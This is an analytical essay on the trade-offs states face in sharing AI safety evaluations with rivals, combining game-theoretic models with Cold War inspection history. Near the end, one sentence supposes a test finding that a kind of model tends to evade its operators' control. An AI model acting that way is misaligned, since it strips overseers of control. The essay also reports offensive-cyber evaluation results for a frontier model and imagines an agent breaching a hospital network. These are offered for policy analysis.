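# What AI Safety Transparency Reveals to Rival States

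## What information about AI safety can reveal to a rival

AI safety information is what developers and governments learn when they test AI systems for dangerous abilities and look for ways to keep those systems under control. It includes models' test scores, testing methods, techniques for making models behave as intended, and reports of accidents and misuse. States have reasons to share some of it, because an attack or failure that starts in one country can do damage in another. They also have reasons to withhold it, because it may show a rival how capable their AI systems are or help the rival improve its own.

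The problem is most pressing between the United States and China, where the size of the American lead is disputed. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. Anything that would help settle such a dispute is capability intelligence, which is information that helps a state judge what a rival's AI systems can do and how far ahead or behind the rival is.

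### An invented disclosure

Suppose that one government sends a rival a short note about a model that one of its own companies has built but not released, to warn the rival that such models are coming. According to the note, the model completed 14 of 20 cyberattack tasks. The note also describes the tasks, the software tools the model could use, the instructions the testers gave it and how much computing they allowed for each attempt.

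The case is invented but plausible. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It gives results for a model that the American company Anthropic had developed but declined to release broadly. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises and completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The results were public, so officials in rival states could read them.

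In the invented case, the rival first learns roughly how well the model performs. It can set similar tasks for its own models and compare the results. The comparison is rough because 20 tasks is a small sample. If the tasks are a random draw from a larger pool, a score of 14 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to about 85%. But the rival cannot test an unreleased model itself, so it learns something new even from a rough figure.

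With a second score, the rival can also estimate the rate of progress. That score might come from another report by the sender six months later, or from running the same tasks on the sender's older, public models. The AI Security Institute published this sort of calculation in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, including its February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks which leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then improved faster than this trend. The institute also tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the network takeover in 6 of 10 attempts, so readers could see how much the model had improved between versions.

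A score of 14 out of 20 also shows that the sender's tests are still hard enough to separate a strong model from a stronger one. With a score of 20, the rival could have inferred that the sender no longer knew where the model's abilities ended. The AI Security Institute was close to that position in 2026, when Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks every time, even though the institute had deliberately set a low limit on computing.

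The choice of tasks gives the rival some idea of what the sender fears. If half of them involve power station control systems, the rival may guess that the sender thinks those systems are vulnerable. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) makes a related point about governments' own use of AI, noting that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data and evaluation standards they use in diplomatic, intelligence and security work.

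Finally, the rival may learn how to get the same performance from its own models. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This significantly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their models. A rival that copied the sender's set-up might raise its existing model's score from, say, 8 of the tasks to 11.

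### Level leaks and know-how leaks

The note in the example exposes the sender to two kinds of loss. A level leak shows how capable a state's systems are, while a know-how leak helps the recipient build more capable systems. The score is a level leak, and the description of prompts and tools is mainly a know-how leak. The recipient can also infer the sender's fears and the limits of its tests. These are collateral inferences, meaning conclusions that go beyond the claim the sender meant to support.

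Learning how capable another country's AI models are may lead a rival to speed up its own programme or harden its networks, but it does not directly improve the rival's models. That information also goes out of date quickly when abilities double within months. Technical know-how lets the rival do things it could not do before, and whoever disclosed it cannot take it back.

In principle, a government can share an evaluation score without giving a rival technical help, by withholding the method. But a score alone means little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, including staff of American and Chinese companies, asks evaluators to document the version of the system, the test environment, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success, because results can depend heavily on the set-up. Much of the information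 a rival needs to interpret the score could therefore also help it technically.

Both leaks differ from espionage because they follow from something the state chose to hand over. Theft may well be the larger danger, since a rival that already holds a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) has little to learn from a test score. The 2024 paper *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes a series of war games about an AI race and lists the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all of them.

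A state that signals deliberately wants the rival to learn its level, whereas in a level leak the state wants to convey something about safety and reveals its level in the process. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, uses American weapons such as the B-2 bomber to study how governments reveal new capabilities for strategic effect. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe the choice as a trade-off, because a state gains political advantage by showing a secret capability but protects its usefulness in war by hiding it.

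Outsiders can find it hard to separate information about safety from information about capability. Li (2026), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, recounted that Anthropic gave a safety reason, the risk of misuse, for not releasing Mythos broadly. Yet The Next Web, in *China champions open AI to the world*, reported that Chinese officials privately feared the model could become an offensive cyber weapon. A commentary in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* observed that the company had told the world what the model could do while refusing to let the model do it. Foreign readers learned a good deal about the model's level of capability but much less about how to reach it.

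### What states can share

Five kinds of safety information come up most often in proposals for exchange. The risks run roughly as follows.

| Kind of information | Level leak | Know-how leak |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | High | Low, if the method stays private |
| Threshold findings | Moderate | Low |
| Test methods | Low | High where they include elicitation |
| Safety techniques | Low | Varies with the technique |
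| Incident reports | Moderate | Depends on the technical detail |

A threshold finding states only whether a model has crossed a line that the testers set beforehand, such as the ability to give substantial help with a cyberattack. It gives a rival only a rough idea of the model's ability, without revealing, for example, whether the model completed 14 tasks or 19. Sharing the threshold itself is even safer. According to the Singapore Consensus, companies and governments may find it in their own interest to share carefully defined risk thresholds, even with competitors.

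In practice, a finding that a model has reached a capability threshold can come with much more information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy for a model that reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious unmitigated risk. Under that policy, the company may give the authorities details of the evaluation's design, its results and any robustness tests. The government would still have to decide what to share with a foreign counterpart.

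Test methods can pass on know-how even when nobody shares a score. Elicitation is one way this happens. Bucknall and colleagues point out another: a good quantitative test of a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to develop that ability a way to measure progress. But the same paper finds little danger in sharing general software for running evaluations, or in working together on tests for false and biased content. Sharing with friendly countries also carries risk. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) deals with government AI safety institutes, most of them in friendly countries, and warns that each additional recipient raises the probability of a leak.

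Safety techniques are harder to classify, because only some of them would help a rival build stronger models. As *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* notes, research that makes AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, and therefore more useful.

Incident reports can reveal more to a rival than they appear to. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 proposal about companies, recommends sharing information about accidents and near-misses so that companies learn from failures faster. Sharing a common definition of an "AI incident" would reveal almost nothing, but a full report can reveal a dangerous capability. If an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network, an account of the break-in shows what the agent could do and, with enough detail, how to do it again. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a 2026 study of companies that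 used a leading model to find flaws in software, notes that every disclosure that helps defenders also informs attackers.

### Why states would exchange any of it

Bucknall and colleagues list several reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. Some risks cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. A leading state may give away a safety measure because it benefits when its rival has fewer accidents. Rivals may also want to reduce the chance of unintended escalation, or to pool money and expertise on a project too expensive for either alone. The Singapore Consensus compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but still share information about aviation safety.

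The wish to avoid escalation is especially relevant to AI. Missiles and aircraft can be counted, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its capabilities are often very inaccurate, so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Governments still see some value in talking. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two countries planned a dialogue in which they would share testing methods and set up an alert channel for serious incidents.

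In political science, *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) offers a more general explanation of how states with opposed interests come to cooperate. It distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each state's policies already suit the others and nobody has to cooperate. Cooperation happens when policies conflict, or might, and governments adjust them to one another. Uncertainty often prevents this even when a bargain would benefit everyone. Keohane illustrates the problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of the used-car market. The seller knows whether the car is sound and the buyer does not, so the buyer suspects a bad deal, and some sales that would have suited both never take place. Governments face the same difficulty with each other's promises, because they need to know both what a partner has now and whether it will keep its word when circumstances change.

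Keohane argues that international institutions help because they reduce this uncertainty. Their rules give members a standard for judging one another's conduct, which lets reputations form. Their secretariats can supply unbiased information to all members more or less equally. Officials who work together for a long time learn things that formal messages between closed bureaucracies would not convey. Keohane also sees an advantage in openness, because a government that hides how it makes decisions will struggle to convince others that it is committed to an agreement.

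On this view, the note about the 14 tasks would be more useful inside an institution. If both governments used agreed tasks and reported on a fixed schedule, each could compare the other's reports over time and notice when they stopped making sense. But each government would still have to believe the other's reports. Keohane cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who asked in 1960 how Americans could prove to the Soviet Union that they were not planning a surprise attack. He answered that telling the truth would not be enough, and that there had to be some way to authenticate the facts.

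Keohane's argument is harder to apply to military rivals, because he developed it mainly from trade, money and oil among advanced market economies. Between military rivals, information that reassures one state may also help it act against the state that provided it, a problem known in arms control as the transparency–security trade-off. To believe the score of 14, the rival would want to see the tasks and the prompts, and perhaps to watch the test or use the model. Each of these steps would make the claim more credible but also expose the sender further.

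Keohane notes that weak states have more reason than strong ones to join arrangements for sharing research, because they have much to gain and little to give, but that these arrangements fail without strong states. In AI, the state that is behind would gain the most from seeing the methods of the leading state, which has the most to lose by showing them.

There are three broad responses. The first is to withhold information, on the ground that cooperating with a rival on AI puts national security at unacceptable risk. The second is to share selectively, keeping to subjects where a rival would learn little of use, such as incident definitions or methods of verification (checking that a claim about a system is true). The third is to welcome visibility, in the belief that both sides are safer when each can see how large the gap between them is.

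## What formal models say about disclosure between rivals

Whether a state should withhold safety information, share some of it or welcome scrutiny depends on what its rival will do with the information. Political scientists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of this problem. The models cover weapons inspections and races to build dangerous technology rather than AI test results, but they help identify the assumptions behind each position.

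### Why states refuse inspections

Arms are expensive, and two rivals could often save money by agreeing not to build them and settling their disputes on the same terms. Such agreements are rare, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can show that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect it. They built a model to explain why states refuse inspection.

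The model has two players, a state that might arm and a state that monitors it. They dispute something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. In each period the monitor either proposes how to divide it or takes a costly action against the other state, ranging from sanctions or an arms build-up to an invasion. If the monitor proposes a division, the other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in new weapons. One period's investment costs k and produces the weapons with probability λ. Everyone can see the weapons once they exist, and their owner can then demand a larger share.

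Until then, the monitor may fail to notice the investment. If the arming state does not admit inspectors, the monitor has to rely on its own spies and satellites. Admitting inspectors raises the probability of detection, τ, but the monitor may also learn things that would help it in a conflict.

Under a deal, the monitor gives the other state a larger share for as long as that state does not arm. If the monitor catches it cheating, both go back to behaving as they would without a deal. A deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, is possible if and only if

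δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight that both states give to the next period relative to this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Probability that one period's investment produces the weapons | 0.2 |
| τ | Probability that the monitor detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | To be calculated |
| k | Cost of one period's investment | 0.5 |
| W | Arming state's payoff from conflict once it has the weapons | 14 |
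| V | Arming state's payoff if the deal collapses before it has them | 6 |
| S | Combined gain to the two states from having a deal | 2 |

The example values do not come from the paper. W, V and S are totals over all future periods, with later periods discounted, so the thing in dispute is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20.

The right-hand side of the condition is the temptation to cheat. New weapons would be worth 8 more to the arming state than a collapsed deal, but they arrive one period later and only with probability 0.2. Attempting to arm also reduces the state's payoff by 0.5. The temptation is therefore 0.95 × 0.2 × 8 − 0.5 = 1.02.

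The left-hand side is what the arming state risks by cheating. S is the largest reward the monitor can offer for good behaviour, because the monitor would do better to end the deal than to give more. The arming state loses the reward if the investment succeeds, since the weapons are then visible, or if the investment fails and the monitor detects it. With the example values, the expected loss is 0.95 × 2 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), or 0.38 + 1.52τ. This reaches 1.02 when τ is about 0.42, so the monitor's spies and satellites must catch at least 42% of failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If the weapons were worth 10 instead of 8, the requirement would rise to 67%.

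### When access destroys the deal

Suppose that spies and satellites would detect only 30% of attempts, but inspectors could raise the figure to 60%. A deal with inspectors now looks possible. However, the inspectors may also learn where the other state's defences are weak, and so improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman therefore add a second condition for an open deal, meaning one that includes inspections. If M is the monitor's payoff from starting a conflict while the other state is open, the condition is

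1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Each state must get at least as much from the deal as it could get by breaking it. The monitor could attack in the next period, which is worth 0.95M today. The arming state could expel the inspectors and start building weapons openly, which is worth −0.5 + 0.95 × (0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 6), or 6.72. The total is 20, but 1 of that is for the current period, which the two states have already divided by the time either can break the deal. Subtracting that 1 and the arming state's 6.72 leaves 12.28 for the monitor. Since 0.95M can be no more than 12.28, M can be no higher than about 12.9.

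In this example, the monitor would get 12 from a conflict without inspections. If access raises that payoff to 12.5, a deal is still possible, but the monitor needs a larger share to keep it from attacking, which leaves less to reward the arming state. If the arming state loses in conflict exactly what the monitor gains, the transparency requirement rises to about 48%, which the inspectors can still meet. But if access raises the payoff to 13, no division of the 20 satisfies both sides. The monitor would do better to attack using what it had learned, and the arming state, expecting this, keeps the inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman call this limit on access the security requirement.

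Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections gave the monitor no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapons were. They assume that a state can achieve only a little in each period before the monitor can react. In their model, agreement therefore fails only when the access needed to overcome distrust would give the monitor too much of a military advantage.

A state's refusal to be transparent is also poor evidence that it is cheating. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, the arming state stays closed even though the monitor already knows it is arming, because it would do worse in a conflict if the monitor could look inside.

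How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. The first requires inspectors to visit a few large reactors and enrichment plants. The second might require them to visit many military bases, because weapons work is small in scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing.

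### Iraq and interwar Europe

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself and his regime. The inspectors wanted to see his palaces and the security office that both hid weapons work and guarded him. The United States was meanwhile helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting an inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

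The recordings are good evidence of Iraq's motives. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That claim is harder to establish, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam may not have settled for disarmament.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It feared France would see this and stop believing in the British guarantee against a German attack.

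In the British case, the government wanted to hide a weakness from a friendly state. A government with a reputation for leading in AI might refuse comparative tests for the same reason, if it suspected its lead was smaller than others believed.

Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to negotiations between the superpowers. Most of the agreements the superpowers reached covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself. Coe and Vaynman chose all their cases to span different periods and kinds of weapon. The cases are convincing evidence that the trade-off can block agreements, but they do not show how often it is the main obstacle.

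### Why AI looks hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examine which technologies make the trade-off severe, rating 24 weapons technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones, so an inspector would have to examine them more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a more widely used technology is likely to reveal more about matters outside the agreement.

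| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which states accept | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology is the most encouraging case. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors need a great deal of access. But such plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspecting one reveals little about anything else.

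AI poses the same inspection problem as drones and cyber weapons. A single model can help a company repair its software and help an army find flaws in an enemy's. An inspector might need to examine the model or its usage records to tell which it was doing, and would then see both commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. They suggest that governments instead try to regulate how states use such technologies, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

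When a state only shares a test result, distinguishability matters less, because nobody is looking for a forbidden military use. Integration still matters, because a general-purpose model's score in one field is evidence about its abilities in others. A model that does very well on a hacking test is probably also a good programmer, and a rival can infer this even if the state shared the result only to warn it about cyberattacks.

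### Whether knowing the gap makes a race more dangerous

Coe and Vaynman study what one side learns from inspecting the other. Two other models cover the case where both sides know how far apart they are, and they differ on whether this is safer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one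 by neglecting safety.

The model compares three levels of knowledge about the teams' capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, the formulas give a probability of disaster of zero when neither team knows any team's capability, even its own, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both.

The difference between 33% and 42% comes from who takes the risks. A team that knows only its own capability is careful if it is strong and careless if it is weak. Since the stronger team always wins, a careless team can win only when its rival is weaker still. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. With maximum enmity, the safety level equals the lead, up to a limit of 1, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it took any more care, the second team would have a reason to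 cut its own safety and overtake.

Two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, and this difference in probability grows with μ. At μ = 4, the risk is about 8% when capabilities are private and 23% when they are public. Armstrong and colleagues call this increase a curse of too much information, but the effect reverses at some values. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% with private capabilities and 67% with public ones.

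Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this structure, with two states instead of several teams, but change the rule for winning. In their model the state with the higher score is only more likely to win. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

Here m stands for decisiveness, or how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

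Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main calculation, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the threshold is m = 6. Below that value, luck matters more, so close rivals who know they are close gain less by cutting safety and quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, a weak state still cuts safety in the hope of catching up, and luck gives it some chance of beating a stronger, more careful rival. If it knew how far behind it was, it might give up.

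The two papers therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. Each finds that public knowledge can increase or reduce the risk, and they differ mainly in whether a small lead guarantees victory. Both also find that the risk is lowest when states do not know even their own capabilities. That finding has little practical use, since a developer cannot test its systems for dangerous abilities without learning how capable they are.

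Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably believe it is high when they expect fast and predictable progress. By that standard, the steady doubling times that the AI Security Institute has reported for cyber abilities would point towards a decisive race, in which public knowledge is more dangerous. But predictable progress does not show that a lead of a few months would be decisive. Decisiveness may be low despite fast progress if the follower can soon reach the same level and still protect itself.

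### Missile races and hostile laggards

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races, including the one to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race.

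This is doubtful, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and so kept building long after it discovered it was ahead. The episode better supports the claim that an unsupported boast can provoke a rival than the claim that accurate information would have calmed one.

Hostility may also change how a state reacts to a large gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses another strategic model, in which a state that is behind holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the state behind is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A government that would see a rival's victory as a catastrophe may take desperate risks when it learns it is losing.

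A leader could also trade knowledge for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact enforces itself because each side loses its benefit if it breaks the terms. When the rewards of leadership are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

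### The case for being seen

Some writers on deterrence start from the opposite problem, that a secret capability cannot deter an enemy. According to Green and Long, states are more likely to reveal a secret military capability when they could replace it with something similar and when the adversary would struggle to counter it.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) gives examples of a state concealing a capability and revealing one. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because the Soviet navy could respond by making them quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States took years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost. In 1983, by contrast, the United States published intercepted Soviet military communications to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This disclosure was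 less risky because other intercept methods were available and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications quickly.

A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the technology was effective while feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA reported no sign of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. In *Article Review 145*, a review of their later article, Holmes (2020) similarly suggests that a navy can reveal that it can hit ships at a certain distance without publishing the missile's technical data.

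Sharing an AI evaluation score without the method would work roughly this way. Describing the specific software flaws a model had found would be more like revealing the submarine secret, since the rival could fix the flaws and the sender would lose any use it had for them.

Visible signs of strength can mislead, however. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships looked weak because they kept their better missiles out of sight. Test scores might mislead similarly if a government chose the tests on which its models did best.

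*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the strongest argument for visibility in AI. It describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. The threat works only if rivals can see such a project coming and tell it from ordinary AI development. A state with modest plans may also want to be visible, because a rival that overestimated those plans might attack without cause.

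The deterrence argument reverses the role of exposure in Coe and Vaynman's model. In their model, a deal fails if inspections make it too attractive for the monitor to attack, whereas in the deterrence argument the ability to attack keeps each side from racing ahead. The two cannot be equally good guides to the same situation, and which is better depends largely on whether a rival would strike only at an extreme project or whenever it saw an advantage. Coe and Vaynman give some reason to worry about the second possibility. In their model, a state may start a conflict because it expects the balance of power to move against it, and a clear view of the other side's progress could create that expectation.

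### Test results without an arms limit

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal gives each state a share of what both save by avoiding an arms race or a conflict. Two governments that exchange evaluation results have not promised to stop building AI, so they save nothing this way. Any benefit has to come from something else, such as fewer accidents or better defences against criminals. If that benefit is small, the harm from even a modest leak could outweigh it. But the governments need much less access than an arms inspector does. A state warned about a dangerous ability can often act on the warning without checking every data centre in the sender's territory.

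In the inspection model, the monitor's advantage is also temporary, because its prospects in a conflict return to their earlier level once the other state expels the inspectors. That is a reasonable assumption for a level leak but not for a know-how leak, which the sender cannot reverse, so the model understates the danger of sharing methods. Green and Long's two criteria have a similar gap because they apply mainly to an adversary that counters a capability, not one that copies it.

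Neither race model lets a state choose what to reveal, a limitation that Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. When capabilities are public in these models, everyone knows them exactly. A real evaluation result is a rough measurement, and the state reporting it may have reasons to exaggerate or understate. The models also leave out the danger that concerns Hendrycks and his co-authors, because neither side can attack the other. In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in a real AI race the state that comes second will probably deploy its systems too. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the loser's safety also matters and found that the risk of disaster was higher, partly because each state gains less from its own precautions.

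The models also assume that everyone already knows how dangerous it is to neglect safety. Evaluations exist partly because developers do not know this. If one government learned from a test that a kind of model tended to evade its operators' control, and shared the result with its rival, both sides might become more careful, even though the result revealed something about the sender's capability level.

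Shared safety techniques are also missing, but the model of Armstrong and colleagues can accommodate them. In that model, each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. A technique that halved this loss for both teams would have the same effect as doubling μ. In the earlier example with two hostile teams, the risk was 33% when μ was 2 and capabilities were private. If the teams share such a technique and completely reveal their capabilities in the process, the risk falls to 23%, because the smaller performance loss more than offsets the effect of the extra information. To break even, the technique must reduce the loss by roughly a quarter. With a smaller reduction, the teams would be worse off than if they had kept everything private. The calculation assumes that the technique does not also help the weaker team build a more capable system. If it did, the teams would be closer in capability,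 and when capabilities are public, the leader takes the greatest risks in a close race.

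## Open Skies and Cold War disputes over inspections and missile test data

In 1951 the CIA studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count and inspect each other's armed forces. It concluded that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Each side would learn what the CIA called "collateral" information, such as the quality of the other's weapons and the training of its troops. Coe and Vaynman, who use the study as evidence for their theory of inspections, note that the CIA tried to estimate which side would gain more. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, because Soviet intelligence knew little about the American programme, but that collateral information would favour the United States, because the Soviet Union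 was a closed society.

### Eisenhower's offer

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete plans of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory without limit. The proposal became known as Open Skies.

In *Open Skies*, Boulden (1990) traces the idea to a panel of experts that met at the Quantico marine base in Virginia that June. The panel believed that the United States was ahead in most military areas but might lose its lead within five years. It saw inspection as a test of whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. If Moscow failed the test, the United States could begin a large spending programme to stay ahead. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, hesitated but came to support a proposal that seemed to offer drama and substance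 at no risk. Washington therefore expected to benefit from either answer, since acceptance would open up a closed country and refusal would justify an arms build-up.

Eisenhower seems to have meant the Open Skies offer sincerely. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records him telling his advisers a week later that its purpose was to end the possibility of a massive surprise attack. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, thought states would be less afraid if they knew where a potential enemy's forces were. Harold Stassen, who was developing the plan, wanted to make clear that it did not cover the design of nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower agreed. The United States was offering to reveal a great deal about the level of its military capability while withholding the most dangerous know-how.

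The detailed American plan, which Boulden describes, was meant to make the exchange even. Each side would list the strength, command structure and location of its major units, along with its military factories. The two sides would hand over similar kinds of information at the same time, in stages, and observers on the ground would check it.

### Why Khrushchev called it espionage

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected the idea within hours, at a buffet after the session. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described him as polite but entirely negative. Khrushchev said the flights would only let each country's intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and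 Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime, and Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides.

Khrushchev's often-quoted description of Open Skies as a "bald espionage plot" comes from Eisenhower's memoirs, published eight years later. In Bohlen's record, Khrushchev more mildly called it a means of gathering intelligence on both sides. The difficulty he identified was real, because a photograph that shows no preparations for an attack also shows where to drop bombs if war comes.

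Equal access would also have helped the United States more. Soviet intelligence could already learn a good deal from American newspapers, maps and congressional hearings, while American planners struggled to learn even where some Soviet bases were. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) attributes the Soviet refusal partly to the belief that the United States had more to gain.

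The problem was worse for the weaker side. An enemy that learned where a country's bombers were based could destroy 20 bombers at two airfields in one raid, but a country with 1,000 bombers at 50 airfields could survive the same discovery. Secrecy also kept the United States from learning how far ahead it was. Few internal Soviet documents from the period are available, but American officials understood the concern. Coe and Vaynman cite a top secret American paper from 1963 that concluded the Soviet Union mainly feared inspectors would find targets and so help the United States destroy Soviet forces in a first strike.

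Soviet leaders also objected that the plan did not reduce anyone's weapons and left out American bases in other countries, from which bombers could reach the Soviet Union. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, argued that one could hide anything from aerial cameras in such vast countries. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, later showed some willingness to accept aerial photography, but only at the final stage of disarmament. In 1959 the Soviet Union again proposed linking the degree of inspection to the degree of disarmament. This link was consistent with a fear of exposure, because knowing where a country's weapons are matters less once it has given most of them up. It would also have suited a government that wanted to look cooperative while postponing inspections indefinitely.

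### What spy planes and satellites changed

American military aircraft had been flying secretly over Soviet territory without permission since 1954. In 1956 the United States began sending the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, and the flights continued until a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. Satellites took over within months. According to the journal National Reconnaissance (2012), the first American photographic satellites, called Corona, gave the United States an exact count of Soviet ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union soon had photographic satellites too.

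Each side could now see the other's large installations without its consent, so the two could agree to limits without admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman illustrate this with two negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either, because inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads. In 1972 the two countries concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) without inspectors. It limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count, whereas the freeze would have limited the missiles themselves.

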